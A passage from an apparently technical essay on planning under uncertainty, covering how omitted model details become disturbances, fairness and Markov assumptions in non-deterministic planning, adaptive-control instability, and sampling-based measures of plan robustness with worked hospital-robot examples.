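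Yoon and colleagues also tested a later version that kept every outcome but treated each as a separate action, so the planner could choose which outcome occurred. In one travel problem, this version succeeded on every attempt, while the 2004 version always failed because keeping only the most likely outcomes had left no route to the goal. The later version was also faster on some large Blocksworld problems, even though its model contained more actions. Their best explanation is that FF could use failures as shortcuts. For instance, a failed attempt to pick up a block could leave it on the table in one action instead of two.

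FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and colleagues ran the later version on the competition's problems, it came first in five of the nine domains and second in the others. Little and Thiebaux (2007) replied in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* that ignoring probabilities seldom hurt a planner's performance on the competition problems.

Yoon and colleagues' own results support that reply. They were surprised that their planner succeeded on more than 80% of attempts in a domain where a car can get a flat tyre. They found that many of the problems did not require a careful choice of route, and that the planner seemed to have been lucky on the ones that did. They also found that the exploding-block problems of 2006 were much easier than those of 2004, and suggested that future organisers use a replanner to help design harder tests. The two competitions are good evidence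 that a planner can ignore unlikely outcomes when it can recover from them easily, but they provide little evidence about domains where it can't.

### When a detail may go

For example, suppose the hospital robot can turn round at a closed door, mark the corridor as blocked and replan. When the door is closed, the trip takes 2 minutes to B, 2 minutes back to A and 6 minutes through D and E, for a total of 10. If the door is closed in 20% of runs, setting out through B takes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 minutes on average, which is still better than always taking the 6-minute route. If the hospital cares only about the average time, the designer can leave the door out of the model, because the planner picks the right route without it.

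If the sample spoils after 8 minutes, however, the route through B delivers a usable sample in 80% of runs, while the route through D and E does so in every run. The model then has to include the door, or the planner will choose the wrong route.

This suggests that a designer may leave out a detail if restoring it would not change which plan to choose. This rule is less demanding than accuracy, since the model without the door is wrong about B in both cases. It also requires less data. The route through B has the shorter average time whenever the door is closed in less than a third of runs, so the 100 observations that put the rate between 12% and 28% are enough to choose between the routes.

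"Plan" here has to include not sending the robot. If all routes carry the same risk, leaving it out of the model doesn't change which route is best, but it may hide that a porter should carry the sample instead. The rule also has to hold for every task the model will be used for, since a door that doesn't matter for deliveries from A may matter for deliveries from B.

To apply the rule, the designer first has to know what could be left out. Alnazer and Georgievski (2023) argue in *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* that engineers should identify the realistic features of a domain before making simplifying assumptions. They drew such features from 20 earlier studies and sorted them into seven groups, including quantities, constraints, other agents and whether outcomes are certain. A designer can check whether each item on a list like this could change the choice of plan.

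The designer should then test the omissions together as well as one at a time. In the original model, the route through B is 2 minutes shorter than the alternative. A slow lift door and a crowded corridor each add 1.5 minutes to that route, and the designer can leave out either delay if it is the only omission. With both delays, the route takes 7 minutes and the robot should go through D and E, so the model has to include at least one of the delays.

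## How does an omitted fact become a non-deterministic disturbance?

If a designer leaves the door out of the hospital robot's model, the door can still stop the robot. The robot drives through to C when the door is open and stays at B when it is closed, so the outcome isn't random. But the model has only one state for a robot at B, so the same move from the same state sometimes ends at C and sometimes at B.

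### Removing a variable

In general, a full description of the world consists of s, the part that the planning model includes, and h, the part that it omits. Let T(s, h, a) be the value of s after the agent performs action a. Assume that the world is deterministic, so T gives exactly one result for each combination of s, h and a.

A model without h cannot distinguish situations that differ only in h. The possible results of action a in state s are then all the results that some value of h would produce:

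F(s, a) = {T(s, h, a) : h is a possible value of the omitted part}

If every value of h leads to the same result, F(s, a) has one member and the action is still deterministic in the model. Otherwise the action is non-deterministic in the model, even though it is deterministic in the world. For the robot at B, h is the position of the door:

T(B, open, move to C) = C

T(B, closed, move to C) = B

F(B, move to C) is therefore {B, C}. In the robot's original model, which lists only C, ending at B is a disturbance. If the designer adds B to the list, the same event becomes an expected outcome of a non-deterministic action.

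If the designer also knows how often each value of h occurs, the set of results becomes a probability distribution:

P(s′ | s, a) = the sum of P(h) over every h for which T(s, h, a) = s′

The door is closed in 20% of runs, so the move leaves the robot at B with probability 0.2 and takes it to C with probability 0.8. The robot's motors work equally well in every run, so the variation in outcome comes from the door.

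Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, turn this step into a rule for rewriting planning models. If the designer drops a fact that an effect e depends on, the new model must allow the action to produce either e or nothing. In their example, a robot's action of placing a block at a new location moves the block only if it is in the robot's gripper. If the model omits what the gripper holds, the action may or may not move the block. They also prove that a deterministic model stays deterministic if the designer drops only facts that no action depends on, such as the colour of the hospital's walls.

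The rule requires the designer to know the full model already. In an earlier version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues discuss a robot that empties a dishwasher using a model without the exact shapes of the dishes or the path of its arm. To list every possible result, the designer would have to reason about all those details again, and the list would include the ways broken dishes can scatter across the kitchen. Designers therefore tend to list only a few outcomes, and the ones they leave out become disturbances.

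Sometimes the robot controls what the designer left out. Srivastava and colleagues consider a model that no longer records which side the gripper approaches a block from. The gripper may end up on the left or the right, but the robot can choose which. They call this angelic non-determinism, in contrast to the demonic kind, where the environment chooses. If a planner treats this as the environment's choice, it may find no guaranteed plan for ending on the left, although the robot could approach from the left.

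### Retrying at a closed door

Suppose the designer adds the 20% to the model, but not the door. In the new model, each attempt to drive from B to C fails with probability 0.2, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A failed attempt also takes 2 minutes, because the robot allows that long for the move before giving up.

If the robot keeps trying, it needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. Including the 2 minutes from A to B, the trip takes 2 + 1.25 × 2 = 4.5 minutes on average, which is less than the 6 minutes through D and E. If the sample has to arrive within 10 minutes, the robot has time for four attempts. It misses the deadline only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, in the model.

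In the hospital, however, a closed door stays closed for the whole run. If the first attempt fails, so do the other three. A robot that retries therefore misses the deadline in 20% of runs, 125 times as often as the model predicts. Extending the deadline does not help, because the robot never arrives in those runs.

The 20% chance of failure is correct for the first attempt, but the model wrongly uses it again for the second. After one failure, the model still gives the move an 80% chance of success, while the true chance is zero. In the bound on a plan's predicted success, the model's error e is 0 for the first attempt and 0.8 for every attempt after a failure.

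A door that sometimes opens during the run falls between these cases. Let q be the chance that a door closed at one attempt is open at the next. The robot misses the deadline with probability 0.2 × (1 − q)³. This is 0.16% for q = 0.8, which matches the independent model, but 2.5% for q = 0.5 and 14.6% for q = 0.1. To predict how well retrying works, the designer needs to know how long the door stays closed as well as how often it is closed.

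Failures can also have several causes. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 5% of attempts when the door is open, independently each time. The first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If it fails, the probability that the door is closed rises from 20% to 0.2/0.24, or about 83%, and the second attempt has only a 16% chance of success. Although the slips are independent, one failure is still strong evidence that the next attempt will fail.

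Omitted facts often behave like the door because most facts about buildings and machines stay the same until something changes them. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, describe a similar case in a simulated lunar base, where a rover has to restore power after a circuit breaker trips. The standard procedure is to reset the breaker up to three times and then wait for instructions from Earth. But a module inside the power unit has failed, so the breaker trips again within seconds of each reset. Permission from Earth works the same way in the simulation, since a refusal holds for the whole run and asking again is pointless. Their system keeps a list of the conditions on which an attempt has already failed.

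Statistics about hidden facts are easy to misread in this way. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes tests in which a language model plans in a deterministic world without knowing every fact about the initial state. The model may receive statistics instead, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time, meaning that 86% of such worlds have that layout. In the other 14%, the move from one room to the other always fails unless something rearranges the rooms.

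Persistent facts can also make separate runs fail together. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day through B. On average, two of them meet a closed door, whether the door's position varies independently from run to run or stays the same all day. But all ten fail on about one day in 10 million in the first case, and on one day in five in the second. If porters can carry up to five samples a day by hand, the failed deliveries exceed that limit on fewer than one day in 100 in the first case, but on one day in five in the second.

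### The Markov property

A model has the Markov property if the current state and the chosen action contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the next state. The model with the door has this property because, once we know that the robot is at B and the door is closed, knowing about its earlier attempts doesn't help us predict the result of the next one.

The model without the door loses the Markov property. A robot that has just arrived from A and a robot that has just failed to reach C are both in state B and can choose the same move, but it succeeds with probability 0.8 for the first robot and 0 for the second. To predict correctly, the model would have to replace P(h), the overall frequency of each door position, with the probability of each position given everything that has happened so far. The reduced model can keep the Markov property only if the past doesn't help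 predict h, for example because h takes a new, independent value before every attempt.

Srivastava and colleagues define the property without probabilities, by comparing a sequence of actions as a whole with the same sequence taken one step at a time. In their example, picking up a block and then placing it elsewhere always moves the block. But if the model leaves out what the gripper holds, the state after the pickup doesn't show that the block is in the gripper, so reasoning one step at a time gives two possible results.

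The hospital has a similar case. Suppose the robot drives from C to B and then back to C. If it reached B, the door must be open, so the return trip will succeed, but the reduced model still lists failure as a possible outcome. The model is too pessimistic after a success and too optimistic after a failure. Srivastava and colleagues prove that whenever a model loses the property, as they define it, some sequence of actions leads to a state where one of the model's listed outcomes has become impossible.

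Losing the property matters because many planners depend on it. A planner for non-deterministic actions usually produces a policy, which gives one action for each state. If the state records only the robot's location, a policy can send the robot to C whenever it is at B, but cannot limit it to one attempt. To set that limit, the designer has to add a fact that records the failed attempt. Adding one such fact for each of the five corridors raises the number of possible states from 5 to 5 × 2⁵ = 160.

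### Fairness

Some planners handle non-deterministic actions by assuming fairness instead of using probabilities. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition: if the agent performs a fair action infinitely often in the same state, every possible effect occurs infinitely often. If the move from B to C were fair, a robot that kept trying would eventually reach C.

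Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, explain how this assumption changes what counts as a solution. A policy is strong-cyclic if following it can still reach the goal from every state it can lead to. "From A go to B, from B go to C" meets this condition in the model without the door, because C is always a possible result of the next attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues show that a policy is strong-cyclic exactly when every fair execution reaches the goal.

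An execution in which the robot tries forever and never leaves B is unfair by definition, so the proof excludes it. The proof is correct, but its assumption of fairness is false in the hospital, where the door causes such executions in 20% of runs.

Fairness is a weaker assumption than independence. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance of n failures in a row is 0.2ⁿ, so an endless series of failures has probability zero. Fairness guarantees eventual success without specifying any probabilities, so it can't be used to predict how long success will take. A fact that stays fixed can violate both assumptions.

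The alternative is to treat the outcomes as adversarial, as if an opponent chose them. An opponent can choose the same bad outcome every time, which has the same effect as a door that stays closed. A policy that reaches the goal whatever the opponent does is called strong. The route through D and E is strong, but retrying at B is not. This assumption protects against persistent failures, but it can be too cautious. If the hospital had no corridors through D and E, no strong policy would exist, even though the route through B works in 80% of runs.

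Rodriguez and colleagues built a planner that lets the designer state which actions are fair and under what conditions. For example, the designer can specify that unloading a trolley will eventually empty it, provided the robot does not keep reloading it. The planner then looks for a policy that reaches the goal in every execution consistent with these statements. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the designer still has to know enough about the door to decide whether the move from B to C is fair.

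Ciolek and colleagues instead let the robot give up an assumption when events contradict it. They object to replanning with a model that has already turned out to be wrong. In their example, a robot moves along a corridor whose exact shape the designer does not know, so some parts may be impassable. The designer writes three models, and in the most optimistic, walking and running always work. In the second, either action may scratch the robot. In the least optimistic, walking may leave the robot where it is, and running may break it.

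The robot starts with the most optimistic model and moves to a weaker one when it observes a result that its current model rules out. Its goal changes too, from arriving undamaged to just arriving, and finally to returning to base for servicing. It has to walk from the start, because a broken robot could not achieve any of these goals. This approach can handle a false assumption only if the designer has written a model that does not make that assumption.

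The technical report *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) still uses fairness, with the same definition as Ciolek and colleagues. Fairness is a reasonable assumption for a gripper that sometimes slips, but designers should not make it just because they have seen an action both succeed and fail.

### Errors that depend on the control

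In control theory, the model predicts the next state from the current state x and the control u, such as a command to a motor. If f is the model's prediction and f_true is the real result, the difference between them is

w = f_true(x, h, u) − f(x, u)

A common approach is to treat this error as a disturbance from outside. TuLiP's *Additional Problem Formulations*, a documentation page for a controller-design toolbox, does this with the equation

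s[t+1] = As[t] + Bu[t] + Ed[t]

Here s is the state, u is the control, and d is a disturbance that may take any value from a fixed set at each step. The matrices A, B and E describe how each affects the next state. The choice of u does not change which disturbances are possible, which suits something like a gust of wind that the controller cannot influence.

An error caused by an omission usually depends on the control. Suppose the model predicts that a command to drive u metres moves the robot u metres, but wheel slip reduces every movement by 20%. Then w = −0.2u, so the error is 0.2 metres for a command of 1 metre and 2 metres for a command of 10. A designer who tested only commands of up to 1 metre might conclude that the disturbance never exceeds 0.2 metres, and then build a controller that gives larger commands. The hospital's door is a more extreme example, because it causes no error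 if the robot goes through D and E.

Earlier commands can also affect the disturbance. A motor that has been working hard may be hot and therefore weaker, so past commands affect the next step through a temperature that the model omits. If the controller responds to weak movement by driving the motor harder, the motor gets hotter and may weaken further. Noise that is independent of the controller cannot produce this feedback loop.

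### Controllers that were stable only in theory

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed how serious these loops can be in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while running because the designer does not know the machine's exact properties. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knows the machine's relative degree, a number that determines how far its output can lag behind its input at high frequencies.

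Rohrs and colleagues simulated a machine whose main part takes about a second to respond to a command. They then added a component that the controller's design left out. Its response dies away about 15 times faster than the main part's, so a designer might reasonably consider it too quick to matter.

They first tried to make the machine follow a signal that oscillated about 2.6 times a second. The machine's output and the controller's settings grew until the system became unstable. When they slowed the signal to about 1.3 oscillations a second and made it slightly stronger, they observed no instability.

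This happens because the omitted component adds delay. The main part alone can lag behind its input by at most a quarter of a cycle, but at 2.6 oscillations a second, the omitted component brings the total lag to half a cycle. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction and increases the error it should reduce. The controller then responds to the larger error by adjusting its settings further.

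In another simulation, the desired output was constant, but a small disturbance oscillated at the slower, apparently safe frequency. The output seemed to settle. Meanwhile, one of the controller's settings drifted until the system became unstable.

The settings drift because the controller changes each one in proportion to the error multiplied by another signal in the system, and the disturbance appears in both. If the error contains a sin ωt and the other signal contains c sin ωt, their product contains ac sin² ωt. When a and c are positive, this term is never negative and averages ac/2, so the setting keeps growing at a rate proportional to that average. A smaller disturbance slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A designer who judged the controller by its output would have seen a small, steady error for most of the run.

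Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the algorithms, as published, were likely to become unstable on physical systems. They based this on mathematical analysis and simulations, and described their arguments about how the instability arises as somewhat heuristic. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted that the simulations revealed a real problem. He noted that several practical systems already monitored their input signals and added small test signals or stopped adapting when the inputs were not informative enough.

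Later work solved part of the problem. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, presents a method that keeps the adjustable settings from drifting past a boundary. It applies to linear machines whose states the controller can measure. The 1985 results show that a proof of stability can depend on an omitted component that seems negligible, but given this later method, they do not show that adaptive control is unsafe in general.

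### What a disturbance can change

Classifying disturbances by what they change is useful because a planner needs different information to prepare for a wrong starting position than for a corridor that is slow to cross. FBK, an Italian research institute, says that its Model Based Planner allows for uncertainty about the initial situation, the effects of actions and the state in which the agent will perform them. A wider classification also needs to cover durations and resources, exogenous events, and facts that neither the model nor the executor can represent.

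The actual initial state may differ from the one in the problem file. For example, staff may have moved the hospital robot from A to D overnight. In the lunar base that Huang and colleagues describe, the inventory lists a spare power module that is unusable. Such errors usually persist until somebody corrects the record, but a robot can often find them by checking before it acts.

Checking is most important before an action the robot cannot undo. Huang and colleagues compared their system, which verifies every precondition before such an action, with FF-Replan's rule of acting on unverified assumptions. In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate observations, FF-Replan's rule led to a hazardous action in 7% of trials, while their system never carried one out.

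An action's effects may also differ from the prediction, as when the robot tries to reach C and stays at B. The executor detects this only if it measures the result. Huang and colleagues point out that a camera may not show the relevant spot after the rover has moved an object. Their system therefore classifies each effect as verified, refuted or unverified. With only success and failure as categories, it would sometimes record an effect that had not been observed.

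An action's duration and its use of resources such as battery power can vary even when the action has the right effect. *Probabilistic Reasoning for Plan Robustness*, by Schaffer, Clement and Chien, describes a planner for spacecraft that represents each uncertain duration or amount by an average and a standard deviation, a measure of its spread. For independent quantities, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. If a robot makes nine moves, each with a standard deviation of half a minute, the whole trip has a standard deviation of √9 × 0.5 = 1.5 minutes.

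An omitted common cause can make this figure far too small. If a weak battery slows all nine moves together, their deviations add up directly, and the standard deviation of the trip is 4.5 minutes. Designers cannot avoid the problem simply by assuming the worst. Schaffer and colleagues also tried a method that assumed very little about the distributions and used a worst-case spread for each total, but in one of their two test domains it was too pessimistic to find good plans.

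No check before departure can rule out exogenous events, such as a nurse closing the door after the robot has left A. The preface to ICAPS's *Workshop on Planning under Uncertainty and Execution Control for Autonomous Systems* (2006) lists approximations in planning and unexpected events as separate sources of uncertainty. The two overlap, because h can include whatever causes an event, but the distinction still helps a designer, who can measure how often doors close without modeling the nurses who close them.

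A single omitted fact can cause several kinds of disturbance. If the door is closed from the start, the initial state is wrong, which shows up when the robot's move has the wrong effect. If a porter then opens the door after three minutes, the robot is also delayed. A designer who counts disturbances only by their symptoms may therefore record three unrelated problems.

The hardest disturbances to detect involve facts that the model cannot express and the executor does not measure. The hospital robot's model, for example, does not track the sample. If somebody takes the sample out of the tray while the robot is at B, the robot still drives to C, every observed location matches the predicted one, and the model's goal holds. The executor therefore does not replan, and it records a success although the delivery has failed.

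## How can a plan's chance of surviving known disturbances be measured?

Plan robustness is the probability that a plan reaches its goal under a stated distribution of disturbances. A designer who knows which disturbances can occur, and how often, can estimate it by running the plan many times in a test model. For the hospital robot's route through B, robustness is 80%, which can be calculated without a simulator. But with ten doors, a weak battery and beds in the corridors, there are too many combinations to list, so it is easier to sample them.

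### Testing a plan by sampling

The test has seven steps.

1. Fix the plan and the rule that the executor follows when something goes wrong. A robot that gives up at a closed door will score differently from one that turns back.
2. Choose which features of the test model to vary, and give them a probability distribution. Here the door is closed with probability 0.2.
3. Draw one case from the distribution.
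4. Execute the plan in the test model for that case.
5. Record whether the plan reached the goal.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new, independent draws.
7. Report the share of successes, with an interval that shows how far the true value might be from it.

If the robot reaches C in 80 of 100 runs, for example, a 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%.

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from random draws, and later papers cite Fox and colleagues for applying them to finished plans. Fritz and McIlraith (2009), in *Computing Robust Plans in Continuous Domains*, cite this work as an example of projecting uncertainty forward from the start of a plan. Percassi and colleagues cite it for measuring how sensitive plans are to the timing of actions.

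### Shifting the times of actions

Fox, Howey and Long mainly varied the timing of actions in an earlier version of their paper, which appeared in ICAPS's *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005). A plan may tell a machine to act at minute 10, but no controller acts at exactly that moment. Their program shifted the time of each action by a small random amount, which they called "juddering" the plan, and checked whether the plan was still valid. By default it did this 1,000 times.

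One of their plans has nine actions, each of which must happen close to a peak or trough of a fluctuating temperature. When they shifted the actions by up to 4 time units, 122 of 1,000 shifted plans (12.2%) were valid. A hand calculation gives about the same result. Each action can move by √10, or about 3.16 units, before it fails. If all shifts of up to 4 units are equally likely, each action is on time with probability 3.16/4, or 79%, and all nine are on time with probability 0.79⁹, or about 12%.

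They also tested a plan from the 2002 planning competition, in which a plane carries passengers between cities. The competition required a gap of at least 0.001 time units between actions that could interfere, and the planner had packed the actions as tightly as that rule allowed. When the program shifted start times and durations by up to 0.001, only 43.1% of the shifted plans were valid. In many of the failures, the plane took off before a passenger had finished boarding. A designer could fix this by leaving a slightly longer gap.

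The program also counted the failures at each action, which helps a designer find a plan's weak points. These counts can mislead because a run stops at its first failure, so later actions have fewer chances to fail. All nine actions in the temperature plan are equally risky, yet in a test of 100 shifted plans the first action caused 22 failures and the last caused 2.

### Three outcomes and an interval

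Percassi and colleagues vary the values that the variables have at the start, including constants such as drag. For a given plan, they divide the possible starting states into three regions:

- In the validity region, the plan is valid.
- In the executability region, every action is possible but the plan misses the goal, as when the car in their toy problem stops too early.
- In the failure region, some action's preconditions do not hold when its turn comes. The hospital robot's plan falls here if staff have moved the robot to D overnight.

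If the failure region is empty, the plan is called execution-invariant for the variables in question. This property is common when the uncertain quantities affect only how the environment develops. For example, a traffic light can change no matter how many cars are waiting at it, although a traffic jam may result.

They define robustness as an expectation. Let I be a starting state drawn from the distribution f, and let V(I) be 1 if the plan is valid from I and 0 otherwise. The robustness of the plan is then

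R = E[V(I)], with I drawn from f

If a plan scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, its average score is its probability of success. For the hospital robot, this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

To get an interval for R, Percassi and colleagues begin with a uniform prior, which treats every robustness from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. After S successes in N runs, the plausibility of a value r is proportional to

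rˢ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ˢ (where the exponent s is the number of successes, S)

This is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1. The 95% interval usually leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. If every run succeeds, the interval extends up to 1 and leaves out 5% at the bottom. If every run fails, it extends down to 0 and leaves out 5% at the top.

### How a 5% error ruins both car plans

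In the toy problem, the car starts at rest at position 0 and has to stop between 99 and 101. The planning model uses exact values for drag and the strength of acceleration. Percassi and colleagues compared a slow plan that takes 25 time units with a fast plan that takes 17 and accelerates and brakes more often. Both are valid in the planning model. For each size of error, they drew 1,000 pairs of drag and acceleration values, with every value in the error range equally likely.

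| Largest error in drag and acceleration | Robustness of the slow plan | Robustness of the fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.54–0.60 |
| 5% | 0.18–0.22 | 0.09–0.12 |
| 10% | 0.08–0.12 | 0.04–0.07 |

The slow plan does better because drag acts only above a certain speed, and the slow plan mostly stays below it. Its results are easy to reproduce. Without drag, the distance travelled is proportional to the acceleration, so a 1% error in acceleration moves the stopping point by 1%. If the plan aims at 100, it can tolerate an error of up to 1% either way. A fifth of the draws fall within that range when errors are drawn uniformly from ±5%, and a tenth do when the range is ±10%.

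The slow plan is therefore either almost certain to succeed or likely to fail, depending on how accurately somebody has measured the car. But it is more likely to succeed than the fast plan for all three sizes of error.

### Plans that nearly reach the goal

A car that stops at 101.5 counts as a failure in these tests, just like one that stops at 150. For many tasks this is too strict, so Percassi and colleagues also measure how far a plan ends from its goal. The designer chooses a distance that is zero when the goal holds and positive otherwise. Robustness with tolerance B is the probability that the plan ends within B of the goal.

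The designer can also look for the smallest tolerance that gives, say, 90% robustness. Percassi and colleagues find this tolerance by repeatedly halving a range of candidates, which works because a larger tolerance can never lower the robustness. If the tester has stored the final distance of every run, sorting the distances gives the same answer.

They applied this to traffic signals on a major road corridor in Yorkshire. The goal was to move at least a set number of vehicles along each stretch of the corridor without releasing too many at its end. They varied how many vehicles were on each road at the start and what share turned each way at the junctions. The test used 10 plans made for different days and 90 cases from sensor records of weekday mornings at 8:00 between 26 January and 15 February 2022.

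Robustness varied considerably between the plans. A plan usually needed a tolerance of about 5% to be 90% robust by the most probable estimate (the share of successes), and about 20% by the conservative estimate (the lower end of the interval).

The size of the sample explains much of this difference. The share of successes reaches 90% when 81 of the 90 cases end within the tolerance, but the lower end of the interval reaches 90% only when 87 do, so the tolerance has to cover six more of the worst cases. The interval may also be too narrow, because it assumes the cases are independent. The period contains only 15 weekdays, so several cases must come from the same morning, and congestion on one road at 8:00 is probably similar in all of them.

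Percassi and colleagues also tested plans for Baxter, a two-armed robot that turns the links of a jointed object until they reach their target angles. They created 1,000 cases by adding random errors to the ten angles that describe the object's initial pose. They drew the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, which they say does not represent any physical system.

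Here the two estimates of the necessary tolerance hardly differed. Percassi and colleagues attribute this to the random distribution, but the larger sample must also have narrowed the gap, since the conservative estimate requires about 919 successes in 1,000 instead of 900. Although they write that the plans tend to be robust, the scale on their chart of strict robustness goes no higher than 0.3, so the plans apparently missed the exact goal in most cases. A plan need not turn a link further than its target requires, and if the link stops just past the target, a small error in the wrong direction is enough to make the plan miss the goal.

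### How many runs are enough

With a uniform prior and N successes in N runs, the probability that the robustness is below x is xᴺ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lower end of the interval:

x = 0.05^(1/(N+1))

| Claim, with 95% probability | Successes in a row |
|---|---|
| Robustness of at least 95% | 58 |
| Robustness of at least 99% | 298 |
| Robustness of at least 99.9% | 2,994 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. A single failure also increases the number of runs needed. A plan that fails once needs 554 runs for the lower end of the interval to reach 99%, compared with 298 for a plan that never fails. Part of the increase is because the interval leaves out 2.5% at the bottom when there is a failure, instead of 5%.

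Fox, Howey and Long reach almost the same numbers without a prior. If a plan's robustness is 99% or less, the chance of N successes in a row is at most 0.99ᴺ, which falls below 5% at N = 299. This is one more run than with a uniform prior, which has the same effect as one success before the test begins. For 99% certainty, they need 459 successes. They also claim in their ICAPS paper that 1,000 successes give 99% certainty of a robustness of at least 99.77%, but the correct figure is 0.01^(1/1000), or 99.54%. The published figure would be right for 90% certainty.

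Running every plan a fixed number of times wastes time on plans that are obviously good or bad. In *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling*, Younes and Musliner instead decide after each run whether to accept the plan, reject it or run it again. In their example, an unmanned aircraft has to evade radar threats, and its plan is acceptable if it fails in at most 5% of runs. They treat failure rates between 4% and 6% as too close to the limit to matter, and allow a 5% risk of accepting a bad plan and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one.

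The test keeps a running score of how much better a 6% failure rate explains the results than a 4% rate does. Each failure adds log(0.06/0.04), or about 0.405, and each success subtracts log(0.96/0.94), or about 0.021. The test accepts the plan if the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it if the score reaches 2.94. A plan that never fails passes after 140 runs. Younes and Musliner's plan failed three times and passed after 201 runs. Eight failures at the start would have led the test to reject it. If the true failure rate is close to 5%, their formula gives an average of about 1,000 runs.

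When even very rare failures are unacceptable, a plan must be tested for failures that most runs won't include. Younes and Musliner suggest combining their test with importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they would naturally occur and gives each one less weight in the result.

Testing many plans and keeping the best also tends to overestimate the winner's robustness. Suppose 100 plans each have a true robustness of 80%, and a designer tests each one on its own 16 draws. The chance that a given plan succeeds on all 16 is 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 94%. The designer may then choose that plan and believe it never fails. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot planner that avoids this bias. It compares different settings of a plan on one set of draws, then estimates the winner's chance of success on a fresh set.

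### Calculating the probability without running the plan

Fritz and McIlraith avoid most of the simulation by working backwards, much as the method for Shakey collected the facts a plan depends on. They start with the plan's goal and preconditions and rewrite them, one action at a time, as conditions on the initial state. These conditions can contain random quantities.

In their example, an agent has 14 units of money and wants to buy something that costs 10. It plans to perform action B, which costs 3, then action A, which takes 0.2 time units, and then make the purchase. While A is under way, the price changes at random. The new price is normally distributed around the old one, with a variance equal to the duration of A times the old price. They find the chance that the agent can afford the purchase as follows.

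1. Just before the purchase, the price must be less than the money the agent has.
2. To carry this condition back through A, replace the price with a normally distributed quantity X that has the old price as its mean.
3. To carry it back through B, replace the money with the money minus 3.
4. Insert the initial values. X has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the condition becomes X < 14 − 3, or X < 11.

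The limit of 11 is 1/√2 (about 0.71) standard deviations above the mean, so the probability that X is below it is 0.7602. A sampling test would need about 7,000 runs to estimate this probability to within one percentage point.

Anything that does not appear in the rewritten conditions, such as prices at markets the agent never visits, does not affect the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of two conditions gives the right answer only if the conditions have no random quantity in common. For example, if the hospital robot must pass through the same door twice and the door never changes during a run, the chance that both moves succeed is 80%, not 0.8² = 64%. When conditions overlap in more complicated ways, Fritz and McIlraith generally have to go back to sampling, drawing all the shared quantities together.

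Fritz and McIlraith also built a planner that uses this calculation to search for the most robust plan. Adding an action to a plan can never raise the probability that all its actions are executable, so the planner can stop once no unfinished plan has a better chance than the best finished one. On problems with uncertain prices and driving times, it used exponentially less time and memory than the same search with forward sampling. They call these results preliminary, and all the problems came from a single domain.

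*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) describes another way to calculate the probability. An ordinary planner first produces a plan without considering uncertainty. The system then turns the plan into a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each step between them, and checks whether the whole mission has at least a 0.95 probability of success. If a mission consists of ten independent tasks that must all succeed, each needs a success rate of about 99.5% to meet this requirement.

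### Schedules with uncertain durations

Robots that share a building also have to be in the right places at the right times. *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning* (Brooks, Reed and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which one robot has to clear a junction before another may enter it, and both have to finish within 24 seconds. An older measure, flexibility, adds up the slack in a schedule. It is 21.4 seconds for this schedule, but it doesn't measure how likely the robots are to finish on time.

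Where the slack falls matters more than how much there is. The robots usually needed between 5.5 and 7.5 seconds to drive forward one unit. A schedule that allows any time in that range has 2 seconds of slack and covers 91.70% of drives. One that allows 7.5 to 11.5 seconds has twice the slack but covers only 6.02%.

To estimate robustness, Brooks and colleagues simulate the schedule many times. In each run, they start every action that the robots control as early as possible, draw each driving time from measured data, and update the time left for everything that follows. A run fails if the remaining actions can no longer all fit the schedule. Multiplying together each drive's chance of being on time would overestimate robustness, because a slow first drive leaves less time for the next.

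They then ran two navigation tasks with real robots, 50 times for each deadline. The simulated robustness followed the actual success rate much more closely than flexibility did, but underestimated it. Their preliminary explanation is that the simulation treats driving times as independent, while a real robot that is fast on one drive tends to be fast on the next. But a robot that stops a little short of its target may arrive early and then need extra time to correct its position.

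Such dependence can raise or lower the result. For example, the hospital robot might make nine moves whose durations are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of half a minute. If the durations are independent and the deadline is 3 minutes later than the average arrival, the robot is on time in 97.7% of runs. If one weak battery affects all the moves equally, this falls to 74.8%. But if the deadline is 3 minutes earlier than the average arrival, the same dependence raises the chance from 2.3% to 25.2%. A tester who measures each move separately can therefore miscalculate the robustness even if every distribution is correct.

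### When the assumed distribution is wrong

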